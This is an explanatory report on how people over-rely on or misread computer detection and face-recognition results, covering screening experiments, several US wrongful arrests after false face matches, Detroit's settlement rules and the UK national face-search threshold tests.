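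Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, draw on their own studies of readers who used such a program, including on cancers it had failed to mark. Previous studies had concluded that the program helped or made no difference on average. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. Readers who said they mistrusted the program could still be affected by it.

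An invented example shows how an evaluation that reports only totals can hide such harm. Suppose there are 100 cancers, of which the program marks 90. Without the program, a reader finds 72 of those 90 and 8 of the other 10, or 80 in total. With it, the reader finds 81 of the 90 marked cancers but only 5 of the 10 unmarked ones, or 86 in total. The program improves the overall result, but a woman whose cancer it fails to mark is less likely to have it found than she would have been without the program.

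Readers need not be lazy or complacent for this to happen. Alberdi and colleagues propose several explanations as plausible conjectures. One is that a more sensitive program usually marks more harmless areas too, and examining and dismissing each one leaves the reader less time and attention for the rest of the image. The reader may then miss an unmarked cancer without having trusted the program at all.

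Another possibility is that the reader notices something suspicious but gives too much weight to the lack of a mark. Some readers may do this openly, cancelling a recall after seeing that the program has marked nothing. Others, who would normally recall a woman because of a faint, doubtful shadow, may start to wait for the program's result and eventually recall such cases only when there is a mark. Each decision looks like an ordinary clinical judgement, and the reader may not know that their standard has shifted.

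These explanations call for different remedies. Telling readers to be vigilant does little for someone who is short of time because of false prompts. Reducing false prompts would help that reader, but not one who has come to assume that unmarked shadows are harmless. A police officer reviewing footage with a detection program could have either problem.

### Marks in the wrong place

Software can also mislead people by marking something harmless in the same image as a target it has missed. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of a cabin bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detector drew a red frame around possible explosives but could not detect guns or knives.

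Each screener saw 534 test images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The detector correctly framed 48 of the bombs and left 16 unmarked. It also produced 32 false alarms, and the researchers varied where these appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags. Another saw them only on bags that held a gun or a knife, with the frame around something else. A third group saw a mixture.

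Screeners who saw misplaced frames missed knives more often than those whose false alarms were on harmless bags, by about eight percentage points. The effect on guns was less consistent, perhaps because guns are larger and easier to recognise. Screeners may have examined the framed object, decided it was harmless and stopped searching. But the mixed group did just as badly as the group with only misplaced frames, although half as many of its knife images had one, so the frames may have disturbed the search of other bags too. The differences between groups were modest, and some may be due to chance.

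The results for bombs are more encouraging. Screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs, depending on the group. Even if they found every bomb that the detector had framed, they must also have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones to reach those totals, so they kept looking when there was no frame. They had trained for years to recognise the parts of a bomb, and the researchers had told them how many bombs the detector missed. But no group worked without the detector, so it is unknown whether they would have found more of the unmarked bombs on their own.

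Huegli and colleagues mention older studies with stronger effects. Students looking for knives in grey X-ray images missed most of them when the software framed the wrong place. In mammography experiments by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Kunar and colleagues (2017), radiologists gained more from marks on a cancer than from marks elsewhere.

### From X-ray images to police searches

The screening experiments provide the closest measured evidence on silent omission because the researchers knew what every image contained. They could count the cancers, bombs and knives that people missed when the software gave no prompt or a misleading one. Police can rarely count such misses in casework.

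Airports get round this problem by projecting pictures of weapons into the scanned images of real passengers' bags, so that supervisors know how many weapons a screener should have found. White and colleagues suggested that passport office managers could similarly insert known matches into candidate lists. In police searches, an inserted match would test the operator only if it appeared on the list. To test the software as well, the force would have to put a known person's photograph in the database and search with a different picture of them.

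The tasks in these experiments resemble some police uses of image recognition more than others. A screener or a mammogram reader has the whole image on the screen and can find what the software missed by looking more carefully. So can an operator who watches a camera feed while software raises alerts. This is harder for an officer who searches recorded footage for a white van. The complete recordings exist, but the officer used the software to avoid watching them, and may stop searching after seeing ten clips of the wrong white van. The screening results cannot show how officers respond when a face database search returns nothing, because every missed item in these experiments was visible in the image.

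Screeners and readers also have a duty to inspect every image, whether or not the software has marked it, while an officer using a filter may be allowed, or even ordered, to look only at what it selects. The airport screeners knew that their detector missed a quarter of the bombs. Police seldom know this figure for their own searches, so they cannot judge how much further to look.

Real work is probably harder than the experiments because targets are rarer. About 24% of the test bags contained a weapon or a bomb, compared with 2% to 4% of bags at airports, even counting the projected pictures. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm when targets are rarer. For all these reasons, the screeners' 60% detection rate for unmarked bombs should not serve as an estimate of what police would catch.

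### Advice that officers already agree with

Few of these experiments involved police. One that did, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), tested whether Dutch officers accept a computer's advice whatever it is, or mainly when it agrees with them. The task did not involve images. Officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

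The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would favour. In the cash machine scenario, they favoured the place near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended the favoured place to some participants and the other place to the rest. Half the versions also included a short explanation, for example that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. The researchers analysed answers from 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios between them and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

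Officers trusted advice more when it agreed with professional judgement. Their average trust rating was about 5.3 for such advice and between 4.7 and 5.0 for advice that contradicted it. Officers who gave higher ratings were somewhat more likely to choose the recommended place. Selten and colleagues concluded that officers are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, than to automation bias. They cite a similar result from an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which decision-makers trusted an algorithm more readily when its advice fitted their stereotypes. Following advice selectively in this way is often called selective adherence.

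The evidence supports selective adherence, but less strongly than the conclusion suggests. The difference in trust was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and even unwelcome advice scored above the midpoint. Neither place was known to be correct, so the researchers could not count commission errors. They originally included a group that received no advice, but left it out of the published analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. Without that comparison, the results do not show how many officers changed their minds because of the system.

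Explanations made no statistically significant difference to trust, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow for an effect as large as that of agreement. A rise in trust would not necessarily be good, since an explanation can persuade people to follow bad advice as well as good. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that an explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or check it against something else, and that its success depends on the officer and the task.

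The Dutch officers may have responded differently from the students who gave in to a wrong label because they were surer of their own judgement to begin with. Carragher and Hancock found that the software's answer made the most difference on the pairs that people found hardest, improving their decisions when it was right and worsening them when it was wrong. An officer who has chased robbers already has an opinion about where they go, whereas someone comparing two unfamiliar faces often has no firm opinion and adopts the computer's answer. This interpretation draws on very different tasks, but it explains both results better than a general habit of trusting machines does.

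If selective adherence does occur, it protects suspects only when officers have a reason to doubt the match. Investigators searching for an unknown face usually have no suspect in mind, so a wrong candidate contradicts nothing they believe. When they do suspect someone, a wrong match to that person will look like confirmation. Selten (2021), in *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, an earlier version of the Dutch study, likewise argues that officers who weigh advice against their own beliefs may catch some of an algorithm's errors, but not those that match their stereotypes.

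The same reasoning applies to a blank result. A detective who believes the culprit is already in the custody database may doubt the result and try another image, but one who thinks a first offender committed the crime will expect a blank and have little reason to search again.

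## Wrongful arrests in Detroit, Jacksonville and Fargo

American police have jailed innocent people after relying on wrong facial-recognition matches, and some of those people have sued. Their lawsuits have made public warrant applications, emails and internal rules that police seldom publish, so readers can trace a wrong match from the computer to the arrest and see which checks officers skipped. Much of this evidence comes from the arrested people's own lawyers, and some of it is still only allegation.

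### Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for the theft, outside his home and in front of his two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. He had been nowhere near the shop. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group whose lawyers represented him, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises the case.

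Detectives sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, who ran the search. Either agency could have stopped the case here by rejecting the picture as too poor to use. The search returned a possible match to a photograph from Williams's expired driving licence. *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2024), prepared for Williams's side, explains that such a result is not a positive identification.

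Ordinary detective work was the next chance to catch the error. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), Detective Donald Bussa never looked into where Williams had been during the theft. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit. Detectives also took no statements from people who had been in the shop and collected no fingerprints or DNA there.

Instead, Bussa prepared a photo line-up, in which a witness looks at a suspect's photograph among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. Police showed six pictures to a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola, who chose Williams. But the contractor had not been in the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the same security video, so the line-up compared that footage with a photograph of Williams for a second time. Police could have avoided this by showing line-ups only to people who saw the culprit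 in person.

Bussa then applied for an arrest warrant. The ACLU says he left out facts that would have warned the magistrate that the match and the line-up were unreliable. A magistrate who knew that the witness had only watched a video might have refused the warrant.

After the arrest, police showed Williams two stills from the video and the licence photograph, according to WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020). He denied being the man in the video. The case collapsed because of the third investigator to work on it. In One News Page's *Detroit says 'shoddy' work led to arrest tied to technology*, James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said this investigator thought the video was not clear enough, disliked the evidence as a whole and alerted the prosecutor. Craig also said the arrest had "nothing to do with the technology" and blamed poor investigative work.

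The third investigator's doubts support part of Craig's view, since an officer needed no new evidence to see that the case was weak. But the technology also contributed, because police had no reason to suspect Williams, who lived about 25 miles from Detroit, until the software returned his photograph.

### How a lookalike contaminates a line-up

A line-up can mislead even when the witness saw the culprit. It works as a test of memory only if an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. This is often roughly true when detectives suspect someone because of an anonymous tip, and a witness who is guessing will then usually choose a filler. It is not true after a face search, because the software selects people who look like the culprit.

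The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, describes how a software match can bias a lineup. Police choose fillers who resemble the suspect. If the suspect is a lookalike whom the software found, the fillers will resemble the culprit less than he does, so an honest witness looking for the most familiar face will tend to choose him.

An invented example shows how much weaker the witness's choice becomes as evidence. Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, and witnesses choose a guilty suspect 60% of the time. They choose an innocent suspect 8% of the time if police found him through a tip, but 40% of the time if they found him through a face search. The witness's choice then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 88% after a tip, but only to 60% after a face search. An officer who treats the match and the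 witness's choice as two separate identifications counts the same resemblance twice.

The same is true when an officer "confirms" a match by looking at the photographs. According to the ACLU, officers did this before the wrongful arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in 2019 and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland in 2022.

A witness can still pick a lookalike from a carefully run line-up. An officer who does not know which picture shows the suspect cannot hint at the answer, and a witness who sees the pictures one at a time is less able to choose by comparing them, but the lookalike still resembles the culprit. Corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or stolen goods.

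### Detroit's rules

Two other people sued Detroit after similar arrests. In July 2019 police arrested Michael Oliver after a false match and a line-up, and held him for three days. His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking, again after a false match and a line-up, and held her in a cell for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not visibly pregnant.

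Detroit had had a policy on its software for more than three years when police arrested Woodruff. Police bought the software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The board also required a supervisor to approve each match and barred officers from making an arrest on a match alone. Officers could get around that last rule with a line-up, because a witness's choice gave them evidence beyond the match.

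In August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public, police chief James White announced stricter rules under which officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime" (Insurance Journal, 2024). Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city did not admit liability, but it agreed to detailed rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

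| Stage | Main rules in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Search | Police may search only with still images, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. |
| Image | An examiner must record the quality of the probe image and reject it if it is unsuitable. |
| Match | A second examiner and a supervisor must approve the lead. |
| Line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the pictures must not know which one is the suspect. |
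| Arrest | A match and a line-up together are not enough. Officers need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders. |
| Disclosure | A report on the match must accompany any warrant request for the person it names. Prosecutors must receive the report in every charged case that involved a search. |

The case against Williams would have failed at nearly every stage. Shoplifting would not have qualified for a search, and the contractor could not have viewed a line-up. Even if police had gone ahead, the magistrate would have received a report listing the faults of the probe image.

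The report must also include the number and dates of other photographs of the suspect in the database. This could expose a chance resemblance. If the database holds five photographs of a man and only an old one looks like the culprit, the likeness may come from the angle or lighting in that picture.

Two of the rules are weaker than they look. The second examiner's review is not blind, because that examiner may know what the first concluded. Another rule bars any image "derived from facial recognition" from a line-up, but if officers can comply by using a different photograph of the suspect, the witness will still see the same lookalike. The requirement for independent evidence offers more protection, because it should rule out most innocent people before a witness sees their pictures.

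The settlement does little about missed culprits. When a search produces no lead, the examiner has to tell the detective, and the department has to count the search in its weekly report, but nobody has to check whether the culprit was in the database. The settlement also required an audit of cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. Auditors were to alert prosecutors if there was no independent evidence. The audit could uncover more cases like Williams's, but it excluded searches that produced no lead. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete, but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

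### Why Detroit's searches fell

Detroit police now run far fewer facial recognition searches, according to BridgeDetroit and the trade publication Biometric Update (*Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*).

| Year | Face searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches at all between 1 January and 15 February 2026.

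The department plausibly attributes the fall to the stricter rules. But the yearly totals don't show how much of it came from the settlement, from the chief's announcement ten months earlier, or from the caution that three lawsuits might have produced without any new rule.

Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, even if each match is no more reliable than before. In 2020 about 60% of searches gave a possible match, or roughly 69 leads. In 2025 there was one lead, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). If one lead in 20 was wrong in both years, police would have had three or four wrong leads in 2020 and probably none in 2025. The actual error rate is unknown, and the department says it has no figures on how often a search has led to an arrest or conviction.

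The share of searches without a lead rose from about 40% to about 89% (eight of nine). Examiners may be rejecting weak resemblances that they would once have passed on, which would protect innocent people. Detectives may also be saving searches for their hardest cases, which often have the worst pictures. With only nine searches, the change could be partly due to chance. In some of the eight, the software or the examiner may have missed a culprit who was in the database, but readers cannot tell from the published figures.

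The department reports no searches in breach of its policy in 2025 or early 2026. This count covers only known breaches, and officers can follow every rule and still receive a wrong match. The totals also cover only requests that the department fulfilled, so they would exclude a tip from a bank or shop that ran its own search and gave detectives a name.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, already had a written order to treat results from FACESNXT, a face search system that many Florida agencies share, as "strictly investigative leads". The order, in force since April 2022, required officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination". It did not explain what evidence would count, how to run a line-up after a face search or what to tell a judge.

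The ACLU's complaint gives the following account. On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security video on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the suspect to other police agencies. The ACLU believes he used the phone photographs, although he had access to the video. The restaurant's manager told him that the man was a regular customer.

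On 15 December James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, told O'Connell that a search had found a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. An officer can easily mistake a similarity score written as a percentage for a probability. The ACLU believes that Walters gave no warning about this and did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. With the whole list, O'Connell could have seen whether Dillon scored well above the others or was one of a dozen men with similar scores.

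O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell answered that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. In January the manager picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Two days later, a search of number-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The file then shows no activity for six months.

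At the end of July 2024, O'Connell applied for a warrant. He cited the match and the manager's choice, but left out the telephone call, the number-plate search, how far away Dillon lived and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days later.

The number-plate search was weak evidence of Dillon's innocence, because cameras do not cover every road and he could have travelled in someone else's car. A blank result therefore calls for the same caution as a blank face search. The manager's evidence was a stronger reason for doubt. She identified Dillon as the suspect and said the suspect was a regular customer, but a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular. At least one of her statements was probably wrong, and O'Connell gave the judge only the identification, which fitted the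 face-recognition match.

O'Connell's conduct looks more like automation bias than the FBI examiners' did in the Mayfield case, because he stood by the match despite contrary evidence that had nothing to do with the likeness. This does not prove automation bias, since he had also compared the pictures himself and may simply have found them alike. The ACLU puts much of the blame on the policy. An officer could reasonably think that a line-up counted as the agency's "own identity determination" and so believe that he had followed the order.

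Each agency involved has pointed to somebody else. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to proceed with a warrant belonged solely to the prosecutors. The Sheriff of Jacksonville, T.K. Waters, whose sergeant had supplied the match, said that if an officer brought him a face match as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACESNXT, said that results are never "matches" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely on one.

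Dillon sued in June 2026. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named as defendants the city, O'Connell, Walters and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County. His lawyers dropped the Pinellas sheriff in an amended complaint dated 13 July. The city has said it does not comment on pending litigation, according to Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

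### Two arrests by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office

Sheriff Waters's own office had a similar case. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran a face search using security footage and got an "85 percent match" to Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. His time cards showed he was at work when the thief sold the car. He still spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

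The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been "the deciding factor". Reason identified only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the witness and his brother. If there was no other evidence, the reply fails, because the line-up depended on the face-recognition match. Having two witnesses did not make the identification more reliable, since the same lookalike could mislead both. Calling Richardson's employer would have provided a check that did not depend on the match.

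The sheriff's office also arrested the wrong man after a search that had probably worked correctly. A sex offender sent an undercover officer, who was posing online as a 13-year-old girl, two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The office searched for the face and arrested the man in the pictures, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes the case, based on a report by the Florida Trib.

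Police wrongly assumed that the man in the photographs had sent them. The pictures did show him, so a more accurate algorithm, a second examiner or a rule requiring a better match would not have helped. Police needed evidence about the account, such as the phone or internet connection behind it. Detroit's requirement for independent evidence would cover this case.

### Angela Lipps and the checks police skipped

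In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police had used face recognition in a bank fraud case and identified her as a suspect. She said she had never been to North Dakota. Prosecutors later dismissed the charges.

*‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post story that ran in The Spokesman-Review, puts her detention at "about six months" in 2025. She was arrested in July, so if she was free by the new year, she was probably held for somewhat less than six months. A report of more than five months would be consistent with "about six".

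Fargo police said that they had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before seeking charges. Whether those steps were adequate depends on what they were. An officer who looks at more photographs of a suspect does not use AI but still relies on the resemblance that the software found, whereas a bank record or proof of travel would be evidence that does not depend on that resemblance.

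A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 found that some police departments had skipped basic investigative steps and arrested people whom face-search software had wrongly identified, without other supporting evidence. It also found that agencies often fail to tell accused people or their lawyers about a search. The findings show that such arrests are not confined to one city, but not how common they are.

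The simplest check in many of the known cases was the suspect's whereabouts. Dillon, Richardson and Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. So did Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested in 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The size of the databases may help explain the pattern, because software can find the closest lookalike anywhere the database covers, while a detective who asks local people for names will mostly hear of local suspects. A distant address gives police a reason to ask how the suspect reached the scene before they request an arrest, although it does not clear the suspect, because criminals travel.

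### Kimberlee Williams and the search nobody disclosed

In December 2019 a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a SunTrust bank in Maryland. An investigator at the bank posted her picture on CrimeDex, a website where police and company investigators share information about suspects. Someone replied that she had been identified "using facial recognition software" as Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma. CrimeDex does not perform such searches itself, and it is unclear who ran this one.

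The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County how he had got the name. He then wrote to two neighbouring counties, Prince George's and Anne Arundel, that a suspect in similar cases there "was recognized" as the woman in the Montgomery case, but he did not mention the software. All three police departments compared photographs and charged Williams, who had past convictions for cheque fraud. Their reports give no sign that anyone asked where she had been or whether she had any connection with Maryland.

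Police arrested her in June 2021. She insisted she had never been to Maryland, offered to take a lie detector test and said relatives could give her an alibi. She spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed, and she learned only years later that her case had begun with a face search.

Three police departments had charged the same woman, which would have made the case look stronger to an outsider than it was, because all three had relied on one tip. Montgomery County police knew about the software and did not mention it when they applied for charges. The other two departments had not been told about it, so their officers could not have disclosed it. A rule about what police must tell a court would therefore also have to make them ask every informant how he identified the suspect.

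Anne Arundel police told the Post that they corroborate outside tips and that an independent court official reviews all charges. That official can review only what officers submit. If officers write in an application that a suspect "was recognized", the official has no reason to ask how good the probe image was or how many other faces the search returned, and the defence has no reason to ask for the candidate list. According to the ACLU, the three-year limit for a lawsuit had passed by the time Kimberlee Williams learned of the search. In 2026 the ACLU asked the three departments to apologise and change their policies.

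A defendant who knows about a search may still be unable to challenge it. In 2015 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 sale of crack cocaine after a search using a poor photograph. According to the ACLU, the software rated the match as low-confidence, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's picture and criminal record, identifying him as the likely culprit. Lynch said the match was false, but did not get enough information before his trial to test it. To examine a match, a defence lawyer needs the original probe image, any edited version, the full candidate list and the scores. Detroit's rules would require police to give prosecutors some of this, including the probe image and any changes to it, but they do not require the other candidates' names or scores.

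### Counting the known cases

Most news reports use the ACLU's count of publicly known cases in which police wrongly arrested someone because they relied on an incorrect face recognition result. The count was 14 in early 2026 and 15 by June. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the lookalike from a photo line-up. The ACLU's July complaint names 14 people arrested since 2019, as well as Lynch. Reason magazine says all 15 arrests took place since 2019, so it is unclear whether Lynch is the fifteenth.

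The ACLU's rule excludes arrests in other countries, such as that of Alvi Choudhury in Britain. It may also exclude the case of the man whose Facebook photographs the offender copied, because the software seems to have found the right face.

Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public. Reid's took about two months, but Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years, so the number of known arrests for a recent year is likely to rise. People who never learn about the search cannot report it, and those who plead guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail may never prove their innocence.

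None of these counts gives an error rate. To calculate how often a face match leads to a wrongful arrest, a researcher would need the number of arrests that followed a match and a way of finding every mistake among them. Detroit made 100 searches in 2023, and Woodruff's is the only wrongful arrest from that year that has become public. These figures do not establish that 1% of searches end in a wrongful arrest. Many searches may have led to no arrest, and some wrong leads may have been discarded in time, while other wrongful arrests may still be unknown.

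The ACLU's list also cannot include cases where a search missed the culprit, unless police arrested someone else. In each false match, either the culprit was not in the database or the search failed to put forward the right name. Once police had charged Kimberlee Williams, they had little reason to keep looking for the woman in the bank. When the Post asked whether anyone else was ever charged, the Montgomery and Prince George's departments did not respond.

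## The threshold of Britain's national face search

The American arrests show what officers can do with a wrong match. In Britain, the main dispute has been about an earlier step, the match threshold, because this single setting on the Police National Database controls which faces officers across the country see. Police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 after learning that the software returned wrong faces more often for some groups than for others. They soon lowered it again because forces complained of fewer leads.

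### Who checks a result

Police have been able to search the database for faces since 2013 or 2014, depending on the account. It holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. POST puts the figure at 16.5 million facial records. Police make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but the number varies widely by force. Between April 2025 and March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 requests while several made fewer than a thousand, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

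According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, both the trained operator and the investigating officer should review a match, and the officer should also consider the rest of the evidence. The officer knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match, so the second review is not blind. Under this procedure, nobody else checks the faces that the operator rejects. If the operator rejects the right person, or the threshold keeps that person off the list, the officer learns only that the search found nobody.

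### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The database uses software made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software for the Home Office. The laboratory used about ten photographs of each of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and film extras and from the police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies, and phone pictures like those an officer might take on the street.

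The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer into a reference database with about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs, chosen to include equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteers' other pictures to see how often the software found the right person. In another 3,914 searches, it left out the volunteer's portrait, so any face the software returned was wrong.

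With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two. It could not process the remaining picture. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, so the laboratory also compared five thresholds.

The first table gives the true positive identification rate, from the searches for people in the database.

| Group | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
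|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| Asian women | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| White women | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

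The second gives the false positive identification rate, from the searches for people who were not.

| Group | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
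| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from a threshold of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. The 0.1% probably represents a single search out of roughly 800, so one more error would have halved the ratio. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five to one, but the gap is 57 percentage points, up from 10. The difference is real at both settings, but the gap is a better measure than the ratio of how many extra wrong lists police would receive.

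Age also mattered. At 0.80 the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

The strictest setting, 0.90, removed the inequality in wrong matches because the software returned no wrong faces for any group. But when the man being searched for was in the database, it failed to find him in 17% of searches for Black men, compared with about 10% for white men and 1% for Asian men. Missed matches harm victims whose cases stall and also some families, because police use the search to identify missing and dead people.

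Police should expect worse results than these in casework. The probe images were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, which is far better than much CCTV. The volunteers' reference and probe images also came from the same collection in 2022, so the software did not have to match anyone with an old mugshot. With worse images, a strict threshold would miss more people than in the test.

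The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's. If every record added the same small risk of a false match, the false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 17% in a search of 16.5 million records. The real figure is probably lower, because some faces attract many more false matches than others, but police cannot assume that a threshold that produced almost no false positives in the laboratory will do the same in practice.

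Laboratory staff also had an advantage over an operator because they knew who was in each picture and could recognise a suspicious result. For 28 pictures with odd results, they could mark the position of the eyes by hand and search again. In some of these the software had found no eyes, and in others it had picked up a small face in the background. An operator who gets no result, or a plausible match to the wrong person, may see no reason to try again.

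### Whose faces appear on the wrong lists

A false match harms the person in the database whom police may suspect, not the unknown person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore estimated which groups the wrong candidates would come from if the people in the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest. The table compares each group's share of arrests with its share of the wrong candidates ranked first.

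| Group | Share of arrests | Wrong faces in first place, no threshold | Wrong faces in first place, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With the threshold, more than a quarter of the wrong faces belong to Asian men, who account for only 7% of arrests. But the threshold also protects Asian men by reducing how often their faces are wrongly returned. Without a threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database puts a wrong face in first place, and in 1,000 such searches about 190 of those faces belong to Asian men. With a threshold of 0.70, only about 130 of the 1,000 searches return anyone, and about 35 of the wrong faces in first place belong to Asian men. The number falls for every group, but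 most for white men, from about 470 to 38.

These proportions depend partly on the test database, which held equal numbers from each group. A real custody collection contains more white men, and therefore more white lookalikes, so the imbalance in police work is probably smaller.

### The stricter setting and its reversal

Signs of the problem appeared in 2022, when the Home Office tested the search after a 2021 update to its algorithm. It found that the updated algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. According to Wilding and Boffey, the tests also showed more false positives for women and differences between racial groups.

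In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced these differences.

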